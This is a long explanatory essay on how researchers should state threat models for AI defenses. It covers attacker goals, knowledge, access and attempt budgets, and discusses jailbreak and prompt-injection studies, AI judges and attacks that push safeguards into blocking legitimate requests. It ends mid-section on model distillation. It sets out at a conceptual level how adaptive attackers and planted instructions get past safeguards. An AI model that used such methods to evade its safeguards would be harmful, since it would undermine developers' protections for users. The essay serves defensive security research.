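# Stating the threat model of an AI defense: what researchers should disclose about the attackers they target

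## What a threat model is and why a defense needs one

A threat model describes the attacker that a security measure has to withstand. It sets out what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, which parts of it they can reach, and how much time, money and computing power they can spend. Cryptographers and computer security engineers write one before they claim that anything is safe. Researchers who build defenses for AI systems have adopted the practice unevenly. A defense, or safeguard, here means any measure meant to keep an attacker from misusing or manipulating an AI system.

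Suppose a developer protects a chatbot with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each request and blocks those it judges harmful. One attacker has a free account and a few trick prompts copied from a web forum. The classifier blocks them all, and the attacker gives up after an hour. Another attacker has a copy of the classifier on their own computer. They can test rewordings on the copy all week without risking an account, then send the chatbot only a wording that has already passed. The same classifier may work very well against the first attacker and hardly at all against the second, so calling the chatbot secure is meaningless without specifying the attacker.

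### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

Both of these attackers are attempting a jailbreak, which means prompting a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The user is the adversary, and the developer's rules are the target. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. To make the model act against the user, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read on the user's behalf. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists emails, PDFs and web pages as carriers. It uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any malicious prompt that overrides a model's original instructions, and calls the planted kind "indirect". The narrower sense is more useful in a threat model because it identifies an attacker who may never have an account with the chatbot.

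Whether a threat exists can depend on the attacker's access, so a stranger on the internet and an employee with a login pose different threats to the same model. Microsoft once published a list of AI failures that included adding noise to an X-ray image so that the software reads a normal scan as abnormal. Microsoft listed the attack as needing no special privileges. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objected that an attacker who gets hold of the file can alter their own copy, but to fool anyone they have to put it back, which requires permission to write to the clinic's image store.

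Researchers broadly distinguish white-box access, where an attacker sees a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and internal workings, from black-box access, where the attacker sees only what the model returns. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives models that anyone can download, such as the Llama and DeepSeek families, as the typical white-box case. Some black-box attackers see more than others. In its tests of image classifiers, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separates attackers who can read the probabilities a model assigns to each label from attackers who get only the final label. Access can also differ within one system. The second attacker in the chatbot example has white-box access to the classifier but only black-box access to the chatbot behind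 it, so a threat model has to state the attacker's access to each part of a system.

The two attackers also differ in method. Prompts copied from a forum are a static attack, because they were written in advance and do not change in response to the defense. Rewording a request until it passes this particular classifier is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts to get past the defense. Existing static attacks were developed against older defenses, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses of machine learning systems, that such attacks may work badly against a new one. They consider a test with non-adaptive attacks to be of very little use.

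Authors break down the description of an attacker in slightly different ways. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), adds the type of AI system and the stage of its life at which the attack comes. The stage matters because someone who can slip text into the training data poses a different problem from someone who types prompts into the finished product. Splitting "capabilities" into access and resources separates what an attacker can reach from the resources they have to attack it.

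### Kerckhoffs's principle

The habit of assuming a well-informed attacker is older than computers. In January 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a reliable military cipher. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant the secrecy of the apparatus (tables, codebooks, machines), not of the key. Even if no clerk takes a bribe, an apparatus held by many people can be exposed in any engagement that involves one of them. A key is easier to protect, and his third requirement was that correspondents could remember it without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

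Kerckhoffs also argued that cipher designers should not assume that an enemy has little time. Some authorities of his day held that a field cipher only had to resist attack for three or four hours, because orders would be out of date by then. He replied that a message from a besieged commander to the relieving army stays valuable for much longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message in the same key.

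*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern wording, that security lies in the choice of keys alone and everything else counts as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Both versions require a designer to plan as though the attacker had already read the design, but neither requires the designer to publish anything.

Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to AI. They consider it unreasonable to count on keeping a defense's method secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system generates anew for each input meet both conditions. A fixed set of random numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the output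 would have been without them can recover them by subtraction.

### The chosen-plaintext game

Kerckhoffs's principle covers only what the attacker knows. Modern cryptographers also specify the rest of the threat model, usually as a game between an attacker and a challenger who represents the defender. A standard example is security against chosen-plaintext attack, where "plaintext" is a message before encryption. The version here follows David Wu's University of Texas course notes, *Cryptographic Definitions*.

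1. The challenger picks a secret key at random. The challenger also holds a hidden bit *b*, which is either 0 or 1.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and sends both to the challenger.
3. The challenger encrypts *m*₀ if *b* is 0 and *m*₁ if *b* is 1, always with the same key, and sends back the result.
4. The attacker may repeat steps 2 and 3, and may choose each new pair in the light of the earlier answers.
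5. The attacker announces a guess, *b*′, at the hidden bit.

Somebody who flips a coin will be right half the time, so being right now and then does not count as winning. The definition measures the attacker's advantage:

|Pr[*b*′ = 1 when *b* = 0] − Pr[*b*′ = 1 when *b* = 1]|

An attacker's advantage is how much more likely they are to answer 1 when the hidden bit is 1 than when it is 0. It is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The cipher is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. An attacker is "efficient" if their running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key, and an advantage is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such polynomial.

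A cipher can be secure or broken depending on how many pairs of messages the attacker may send. Suppose a cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker first sends the pair "attack" and "defend", then the pair "attack" and "attack". If the two replies match, the first one encrypts "attack" and the bit is 0; if they differ, the bit is 1. The attacker is right every time without learning anything about the key. Yet some ciphers of this sort are secure under a weaker definition in Wu's notes, which allows the attacker only one pair.

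A stronger definition also lets the attacker have ciphertexts decrypted, except any that the challenger has just supplied. Without that exception, no cipher could meet the definition, because every attacker could win by having the challenger's ciphertext decrypted.

Cryptographers assume an attacker can get messages of their own choosing encrypted on demand, even though few real eavesdroppers can. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a set of university notes, explains that a system that is secure against a strong attacker is also secure against a more limited one. Carlini and colleagues reason the same way about AI, where robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box attacker, but not the reverse. However, seeing some white-box attacks fail doesn't establish white-box robustness, so a researcher can't infer black-box robustness from those failures.

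### A claim that somebody could refute

Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "an integral component of the defense itself". They were writing about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine learning system err, at a time when other researchers were quickly overturning most newly proposed defenses. They argue that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it, and that without a threat model, the claim made for a defense is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

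Suppose a paper claims only that a new filter makes an image classifier robust. If the claim covers every attacker, it is false even without an experiment, because an attacker with no constraints could change the model's parameters, corrupt the data before it reaches the model, or alter the image until it shows something else. If the claim covers only some attackers but the paper doesn't specify which, no experiment can count against it, because the authors can respond to any successful attack by saying they never had that attacker in mind.

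A stated threat model also limits what critics can count as a break. If a paper claims robustness to changes no larger than 1.5 on one particular measure of distance between images, an attack has to stay within that limit to refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues would welcome an attack that succeeds under a different measure as useful research, since it may show that the defense has little practical value. But that attack would not break the defense, because the paper claimed no robustness under that measure.

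Requiring a falsifiable claim sets only a minimum. An author can still choose an attacker so weak that the claim is testable and true but uninteresting. Carlini and colleagues recognize this problem and reject outright the threat model in which the attacker does not know that the defense exists. They are more lenient toward the convention, common in image research, of allowing only tiny changes to the picture. They admit that it matches real threats poorly, but argue that a system that fails even under this restriction will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions. That justifies running the test, but it gives little reassurance about a system that passes. A paper therefore needs a separate argument that its stated attacker resembles one worth worrying about.

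### Measurement in place of proof

Cryptographers, unlike most AI researchers, can use a threat model to write a security proof. As Villa and colleagues recount, designers of early modern ciphers also relied on plausible reasoning, and people considered a cipher secure until somebody broke it. Cryptographers then learned to write proofs by reduction, which show that anyone who could win the game could also solve some well-studied mathematical problem. If that problem is hard, the proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

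That condition might not hold. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that existing definitions cover attackers who use AI, as long as those attackers are efficient. But as AI gets better at discovering attacks, it challenges the belief that the underlying problems are hard. Still, a cryptographer can name the assumption that security depends on, and other people can spend decades trying to break it.

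Most AI defenses have no such assumption to name. The exceptions are those Dong and colleagues list as certified defenses, which are proven robust under particular threat models, such as small changes to an image. For the rest, the evidence is that people attacked the defense and failed. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal": the defender has to show that no attack works, and usually can't compute the worst case exactly. Random testing is a poor substitute. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Finding it takes a deliberate search, so the result depends on how hard and how cleverly people looked.

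The winning condition is also less clear-cut for AI systems. In the chosen-plaintext game, the referee only has to compare two bits. Villa and colleagues adapt the game format to AI systems, with attacker powers that can be switched on or off, such as seeing the model, adding text to what it reads, or adding data to its training. To define a loss, however, they have to assume a rule that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and they concede that no algorithm can define when a general-purpose system's answer is correct or useful. For example, an assistant that answers "what is my next meeting?" with "the one which follows your current meeting" is correct but unhelpful. Deciding whether an answer is harmful also takes judgment, so a test of a defense needs a human or another model to act as judge, and either can make mistakes.

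The usual measure is therefore an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Researchers have to say which share they mean. The counting varies even for image classifiers. Dong and colleagues count only images that the classifier got right before the attack if the attacker wants any wrong label, but all images if the attacker wants a particular one. Language models require more to be specified. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the success rate as an estimate of a probability that only a threat model can define. For jailbreaks, that threat model has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest and how often each comes up, and the attacker's constraints, resources and information. If two studies differ on any of these, comparing their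 rates can be like comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another.

Medical researchers would notice that mistake, but it is easy to miss in AI security because a named attack sounds like a fixed procedure. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on jailbreaks and defenses against them, reports that different papers run the same named attack with different query budgets (the number of times the attacker may call the system), model settings and judges. Two papers can therefore report quite different success rates for the same attack and both be right.

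## The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

An attack success rate means little until researchers define success, and they should base that definition on the attacker's goal. A goal such as "misusing the chatbot" is too vague to test. Researchers should specify who would be harmed, which output or action counts as success, and who or what decides whether it happened.

The attacker's goal needs careful definition even for image classifiers, where anyone can compare two labels. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested defenses on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose labels include many breeds of dog. Mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is an error, but hardly one worth attacking a system to get, so they aimed each ImageNet attack at one particular wrong label, picked in advance. A defender, however, needs to show that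 attackers can't get any wrong label, because stopping them from getting one chosen label is easier.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A refusal is a good result against a jailbreak, where the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, so a refusal may be nearly as bad for them as the attack.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the injection attacker's goal as a condition that a program can check. The paper studies agents, which are models that carry out a user's task by calling tools such as email or banking software. The attacker plants text in material the agent will fetch, and the text asks for a different task, such as sending money to the attacker. The attacker succeeds if the complete record of the run, with every tool call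 and every reply, shows that the agent carried out the planted task. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, has a separate checker for each planted task and each user task. A checker can test whether the money left the account, for example, so nobody has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful.

An agent that refused every request would defeat this attacker every time and be useless. He and colleagues therefore ask three things of a defense and measure each separately:

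- **Attack success rate:** the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.
- **Benign utility:** the share of runs without any attack in which the agent completes the user's task, compared with the same model undefended.

An agent that spots the planted text and stops work keeps attack success low but also scores low on utility under attack. Both figures can also be high, since an agent may book the user's flight and pay the attacker in the same run. If a paper reports only one figure, readers can't infer the other.

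### Who decides that a jailbreak worked

Jailbreak researchers rarely have a checker of this kind. They usually have another AI model judge whether an answer is harmful, so the judge's mistakes affect the result.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how large those mistakes can be. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Outputs rated 3 or higher, meaning at least partial compliance, counted as harmful. Four AI judges from the research literature classified a balanced selection of the same outputs with an average accuracy between 50% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

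Errors of this size can reverse a ranking of attacks. One of the five attacks tries up to 10,000 small variations of a prompt for a single request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. Each variation gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, this attack appeared strongest but came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The accuracy figure covers only outputs that an earlier automated judge had flagged as harmful, because people labeled only those to save effort. The set therefore lacks most of the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly, and the judges would be more accurate across all outputs. But researchers count flagged outputs to calculate a success rate, so errors on these outputs distort that rate the most.

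The human labels also reflect a choice about the attacker's goal. The labelers looked for willingness to comply, so an answer could count as harmful even if its code would not run or its instructions would fail. That makes sense for measuring whether the model broke its developer's rules, but an attacker who needs something that works would have succeeded less often in the same experiment. Authors need to say whether they are counting willingness to comply or working answers.

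In *AlcaTRAz*, a paper on a jailbreak defense of the same name, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 10. A 10 means the model answered the harmful request completely and directly, and a 0 means it gave no answer or an unrelated one. To choose a judge, they had five people rate 1,104 responses and compared 15 open-weight models with the raters' consensus. The best model's scores differed from the consensus by 1.42 points on average, against a human benchmark of 2.11. This is better evidence than most papers offer for their judge, but it covers only three attacks, while the main experiments use 22. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the combination of attack and model.

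### Goals that no attacker has

A precisely stated condition may not match any real attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed the literature on defending classifiers against altered inputs and concluded that most of it dealt with "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They reconstructed a common set of rules from well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an image chosen at random, may change it only very slightly, and wins if the classifier then misclassifies it.

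The usual justification was that a person must not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to follow that rule, and found no compelling example. Many papers mentioned an attacker who alters a stop sign so subtly that only self-driving cars misread it. But someone who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Neither requires any knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works every time. Carmakers already have to plan for missing signs, since wind can blow them over.

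Real attackers face other limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright detector, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. The picture may change a great deal as long as the match remains watchable. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
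|---|---|
| A given input, changed too little for a person to notice | No compelling case found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks ordinary to a person | Wearing a disguise past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Any input that carries a particular payload | Spam that still advertises; malware that still runs |
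| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes faces |

Moving down one row can change whether a defense works. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defense for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had tried and failed to break it under the small-change rules, but it failed on every image once the attacker could alter the background freely while leaving the digit legible. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, typically needed about six tries to cause an error.

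The MNIST result is compatible with Carlini and colleagues' case for running small-change tests, but it shows that passing them proves little. One of Gilmer's co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, adds that work on tiny changes can be useful basic research with security benefits later on. Gilmer and colleagues jointly advise researchers either to justify their choice of attacker with at least one real system or to give a reason for the work other than security. As a good example, they cite researchers who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling telltale words and built a filter to handle the misspellings. The filter was far from perfect, but it addressed something attackers were doing at the time.

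In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) criticize language model researchers for combining too many goals into one score. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it. Such a model will quote copyrighted text to anyone who asks, without any attack, and its overall score will make it look easy to attack.

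Schwinn and colleagues want each test to have one narrow goal. A test might measure only whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or researchers might train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. The attacker's goal is then to extract the key, and nobody can dispute whether the attack succeeded. Because the researchers know beforehand that some input reveals the key, a failed attack shows that the attack is weak, not that the model is safe.

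Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that a simplified goal can drift away from real threats. People have got past most leading models with quite simple rewordings of harmful requests that automated attacks had missed. Schwinn and colleagues answer that narrow tests should supplement the study of real systems, not replace it. Read that way, their position does not conflict with that of Gilmer and colleagues. Extracting a key is a good goal for comparing two attack methods, and it becomes a toy game in the bad sense only if a paper goes on to claim that the defense would protect a public chatbot.

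### The attacker who wants refusals

Almost all jailbreak research assumes that the attacker wants more help than the model should give. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) considers an attacker who instead wants to deny legitimate users the service, by making a safeguard misclassify ordinary requests as dangerous. In one scenario, the safeguard Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 97% of users' requests.

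The attacker in that scenario could see the safeguard's parameters and add text to what the users sent, which requires access to the users' software. Few attackers have that access, and the threat is narrower than a jailbreak that anyone can type, but it could still cost a hospital or a bank more money.

A test that counts every refusal as a safe outcome would give this attack a perfect score. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that their own scale, which gives the best possible score for no answer, does not measure attacks on availability. They add that a defense that suppresses many answers could itself amount to a denial of service. They also test harmless questions, but regard this as only a partial check. In a prompt-injection test, the utility-under-attack figure would show the problem, because the agent would have stopped completing its users' tasks.

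### What the attacker can see

Once the goal is fixed, the author has to say what the attacker has to work with. Athalye and colleagues found that researchers used "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" for slightly different things, and they preferred to list what a defender might reveal or keep secret:

- the model's architecture, meaning how its layers and connections are arranged;
- its parameters;
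- the training algorithm and the training data;
- any randomness in the running system, where an attacker might know the actual values or only how the system draws them;
- if the parameters are secret, whether the attacker can send queries, and what comes back.

Each level of access supports a different way of searching for a successful attack. An attacker with the model's parameters (white-box access) can calculate how a small change to an input would move the model toward the desired error, make the change, and repeat. Researchers often test with white-box access for this reason, even when they expect no real attacker to have it.

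An attacker who sees only the probabilities the model assigns to its answers cannot do the calculation directly. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, describe two alternatives. The attacker can send many slightly different inputs and estimate the useful direction from how the probabilities shift. Or the attacker can use the answers to train a substitute model, attack the substitute with full access, and try the resulting attack on the original.

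If the system returns only a final decision, the attacker learns whether an attempt worked but not how close it came. Users of a commercial chatbot are in roughly this position because they see only the finished text. Schwinn and colleagues note that these users usually cannot make the model give the same answer twice.

An attacker who cannot send any queries may still succeed by preparing the attack on a different model. Schwinn and colleagues recall that in 2023 researchers developed attacks on open-weight models that also worked on the largest proprietary ones. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore does not prevent attackers from using white-box methods against it. Some of the proprietary models later withstood the same attacks, but outsiders could not tell whether the developers had made the models more robust or had put a filter in front of them. A filter that recognizes known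 attacks may not stop new ones, so readers need to know which defense was used.

White-box access helps an attacker less against language models than against image classifiers. Text is made of discrete pieces, so an attacker cannot change it by tiny amounts in a calculated direction. In 2025 Schwinn and colleagues reported that automated attacks still did worse than skilled people writing prompts by hand. Giving the attacker the model's parameters is a generous assumption, but the test of the defense may still be weak.

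Small differences in what the attacker knows can matter too. Athalye and colleagues let their attacker know how a defense generated its random numbers but not the numbers themselves. One of the defenses they broke cuts images into patches and rebuilds them from patches of clean images. Its developers told Athalye and colleagues that it might hold up better against an attacker who lacked complete information about that process. Perhaps it would, but that would be a weaker claim, and readers could evaluate it only if the paper stated it.

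### Where the attacker can write

For prompt injection, the attacker's write access matters more than their read access. He et al. divide an agent's inputs by whether the attacker can write to them. The attacker can write to the "data channel", which is everything the agent's tools return, such as documents, web pages, emails and database records. The attacker cannot tamper with the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, the agent's own actions, the model's parameters or the software that runs the agent. Hijacking the agent by breaking into that software is outside this threat model.

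The assumption is generous to the attacker within the data channel, since it lets them replace a whole document or web page with any text. Someone who posts a product review controls only a few lines of a page that other people wrote. A defense that holds against the stronger attacker should also hold against the reviewer.

The attacker also needs a way to learn what worked. He et al. let their adaptive attacker watch how the agent behaves and revise the planted text. A stranger who plants text on a web page does not normally see what other people's agents do with it, but if the agent is a commercial product, the stranger can open an account and practice. Researchers should state in the threat model whether the attacker can practice this way.

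He and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows all the technical details of the defense except secret credentials. Their defense consists of additional training, so it is unclear whether "technical details" include the resulting parameters. All six adaptive attacks they ran are black-box. The results therefore apply to an attacker who understands the method and can watch the agent, but they do not show what an attacker with a copy of the trained model could do.

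### What the attacker knows about the defense

An attacker may have complete access to a model and no idea that anything protects it. Knowledge of the defense therefore needs its own line in a threat model, and the AlcaTRAz paper shows how to write one. The defense inserts punctuation marks at certain places in every prompt before the model reads it, in the hope of disrupting the exact wording on which many jailbreaks depend. A search program learns where to put the marks and which ones to use, and the result is a fixed rule. Reš and colleagues describe three attackers:

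- The **defense-unaware** attacker prepares jailbreaks for the bare model and does not know that a defense exists.
- The **defense-aware** attacker knows that something alters the prompts, but not the particular rule.
- The **rule-aware** attacker knows the rule and can tune an attack against the complete system.

The AlcaTRAz paper tests only the defense-unaware attacker, using 22 fixed types of attack on 33 open-weight models. The most common score for an attacked model fell from 10 to 2 on the paper's scale, while the average score for harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. The paper calls the defense-aware attacker realistic but does not test one. It does not claim robustness against the rule-aware attacker, and it presents AlcaTRAz as one layer among several.

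Carlini and colleagues would reject a defense that assumed an attacker who didn't know it existed. Reš and colleagues avoid the worst of that criticism because they state that their scores apply only to attackers who copy old jailbreaks. Developers can then decide whether those attackers are their main concern. If the paper had reported the drop from 10 to 2 without describing the attacker, many readers would have taken it as a result about jailbreaks in general.

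The gap between the defense-aware and the rule-aware attacker depends on how well the rule stays secret. The paper shows a learned rule in a worked example, so any service that adopted that rule unchanged would face rule-aware attackers from the start. A service could run the search again and keep its own rule private. That would help only if the rule behaved like a key in Kerckhoffs's sense rather than like the cipher machine, meaning that attackers could not work it out from the model's answers and the service could easily replace it whenever it leaked.

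### How much knowledge to grant

Researchers disagree about how much a reasonable threat model should assume the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep the parameters and training data secret, but they argue that a compelling threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers assume far too much in attackers' favor. Reviewers, they say, expect a defense to survive an attacker with direct and unlimited access to the model, but real models are part of larger systems with passwords, activity logs and security staff. They examine a 2023 paper from a leading security conference about a hospital that uses a model to flag suspicious access to patient records. The attacker in that paper is a nurse or doctor who has white-box access to the model and tries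 to evade it.

Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get such access, since the hospital's IT staff would run the detector. Someone in IT could get it, but could also bypass the detector altogether. The attacker's knowledge of the records is just as doubtful. Even the partial-knowledge version of the attack assumes that the attacker knows about 30% of a week's access requests, or 24,749, but a physician who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would observe 140.

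This is a strong case against one attack paper, but a weaker one against Athalye and colleagues, who used white-box access because they were testing defenses that were claimed to withstand it. Their general minimum is lower.

To gather evidence beyond single cases, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed people who build or work with AI systems in industry (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). They ran the anonymous survey between April and July 2023, recruiting through personal contacts, social media and professional chat groups, and excluded people who said they worked only with a product such as ChatGPT. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question. Each participant chose one project and reported which parts of it a third party could access.

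The most common arrangement, found in 32.8% of the systems, let outsiders send inputs and see the outputs but nothing more. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 1.8% gave them access to everything, including the training data and the parameters. For a further 25.1%, respondents skipped at least one of the four relevant questions. Grosse and colleagues then worked out which systems were open to evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to make a trained model err. White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of the systems and black-box evasion for 34.6%.

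Grosse and colleagues found that all six attack types they considered were possible somewhere in their sample, so the standard threat models do describe real situations. But they conclude that research is often "too generous with the attacker". Much of their evidence for this concerns quantities, such as how many queries an attacker may send or how much of the training data an attacker can alter.

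The survey conflicts with the minimum set by Athalye and colleagues less than it may appear to. Its access questions covered training data, parameters, test data and outputs, but not whether outsiders know the architecture or the training algorithm, which are two of the three items in that minimum. On the third, query access, the survey does count against a universal minimum, because 48.1% of participants said that outsiders could not query their model and 39.5% said that they could. An attacker who can query freely may be the wrong one to plan for when the model is internal and no outsider can reach it. Public chatbots, however, are built to take queries from outsiders, and the survey excluded people who worked only with a public chatbot.

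The usual objection to the survey is that secrets leak. Participants reported only the access they knew about and had permitted, and Grosse and colleagues warn that real threat levels may be higher. Some of the participants' other answers suggest why. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model on their own data. If the original model is public, an outsider who identifies it knows the architecture and may have a close copy to practice on. Many participants who kept their training data closed had collected some of it from public sources, where someone could have tampered with it beforehand.

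Schwinn and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle here. Grosse and colleagues similarly argue that a security assessment should not depend on query limits, since a company can tighten or loosen them at any time.

The two camps are largely answering different questions. Schwinn and colleagues favor white-box tests because they think academic research should aim more at lasting insight into robustness than at protecting any system in use today. A well-informed attacker is the right choice for that purpose, because a result that depends on secrecy no longer holds once the secret is known. A hospital deciding whether to install a detector next month needs to know about the people who can access the system. A defense that stops them may be worth having even if someone with the parameters could defeat it.

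A paper can serve both readers by reporting two results. The first covers an attacker who knows the architecture and the training method and can send queries. The second covers an attacker with only the access that a particular deployment gives, and it comes with a list of what has to stay secret for the result to hold. If one of those secrets gets out, the hospital can use the first result to see how much protection it has left.

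## The attacker's resources: attempts, data, computing power, money and skill

Two attackers with the same goal, knowledge and access can get very different results if one can make a hundred times as many attempts. Attempts are the easiest resource to count, but attackers also use data, computing power, money and skill. Researchers should state a limit for each resource or say that there is none.

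### Repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds of the next one. The attacker fails *N* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 500 times has a 99% chance. A paper could report the attack success rate against the same defense as 1% if it counts attempts, or as 63% if it counts tasks and allows 100 tries at each.

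By the same formula, a defense that cuts the attacker's success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success from 69 to 693. That increase will barely matter to someone who can leave a script running overnight, but someone who risks losing an account with each failure might give up.

In practice attempts are rarely independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get past a defense than others. If a defense always fails on one harmful request out of 100 and never fails on the other 99, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, but an attacker who tries every request 500 times still gets only one of them. When *p* is an average over requests of uneven difficulty, the formula overstates how many the attacker will get, because extra tries at an easy request don't help with a hard one. It also overstates success when the model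 always gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, and a developer may close the account before the attacker has finished. The formula can understate success when an attacker learns from each failure, since later attempts are better than the first.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) gives some idea of which effect is larger. It compares the usual static test, in which the attacker sends one prompt from a fixed benchmark and never sees the reply, with an attacker who gets ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The paper describes the static test as the special case *N* = 1. The attacker with ten attempts was itself a language model, which wrote a prompt, read the reply and revised the prompt.

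They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three defenses. The "self-reminder" adds a note about the model's safety obligations after the user's message. "Spotlighting" puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. The layered defense does both, then has the model reread its own answer and withhold it if it looks harmful. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate.

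| Model and defense | One fixed prompt | Formula, ten attempts | Observed, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 98% | 74.3% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 93% | 60.3% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 90% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 64% | 45.0% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 91% | 47.7% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 57% | 16.3% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 52% | 31.3% |
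| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 34% | 11.7% |

In every row, the observed rate is well above the one-attempt rate but below the formula's prediction. The comparison is rough because the attacking model wrote its own prompts, and the success rate of its first attempts differed from that of the fixed prompts by up to seven percentage points. That difference matters a great deal when the starting rate is 4%, but less for undefended Qwen, where the formula would predict 96% even from a first-attempt rate of 27%. The observed rates most likely fell below the formula because some requests were much harder than others, or because the attacker's rewordings were too alike, and this outweighed whatever the attacker learned.

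The attacker may not have learned much from reading the model's replies. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, Bayoumi and colleagues hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. It still succeeded on 70 requests without a defense and 41 against the layered defense, compared with 72 and 48 when it could read the replies. Neither difference was statistically significant, although a sample of 100 could easily miss a real effect of seven points. Making refusals less informative probably won't slow attackers down much, at least on this model.

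The number of attempts can also change which defense looks better. On Llama, a test with a single fixed prompt can't distinguish spotlighting from the self-reminder (attack success rates of 7.0% and 8.0%), but after ten attempts spotlighting lets through almost twice as many requests as the self-reminder. A paper that gave success rates at one, ten and a hundred attempts would show this change and let developers find the rate that matches their own limit on attempts. Because ten attempts is still a small number, Bayoumi and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

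### Queries, prompts and the interface

A jailbreaker usually needs one success, while someone who wants to copy a model needs thousands of good answers, so a single count of attempts doesn't describe the second attacker's budget very well.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same without permission by sending a commercial model thousands of questions and training on the replies.

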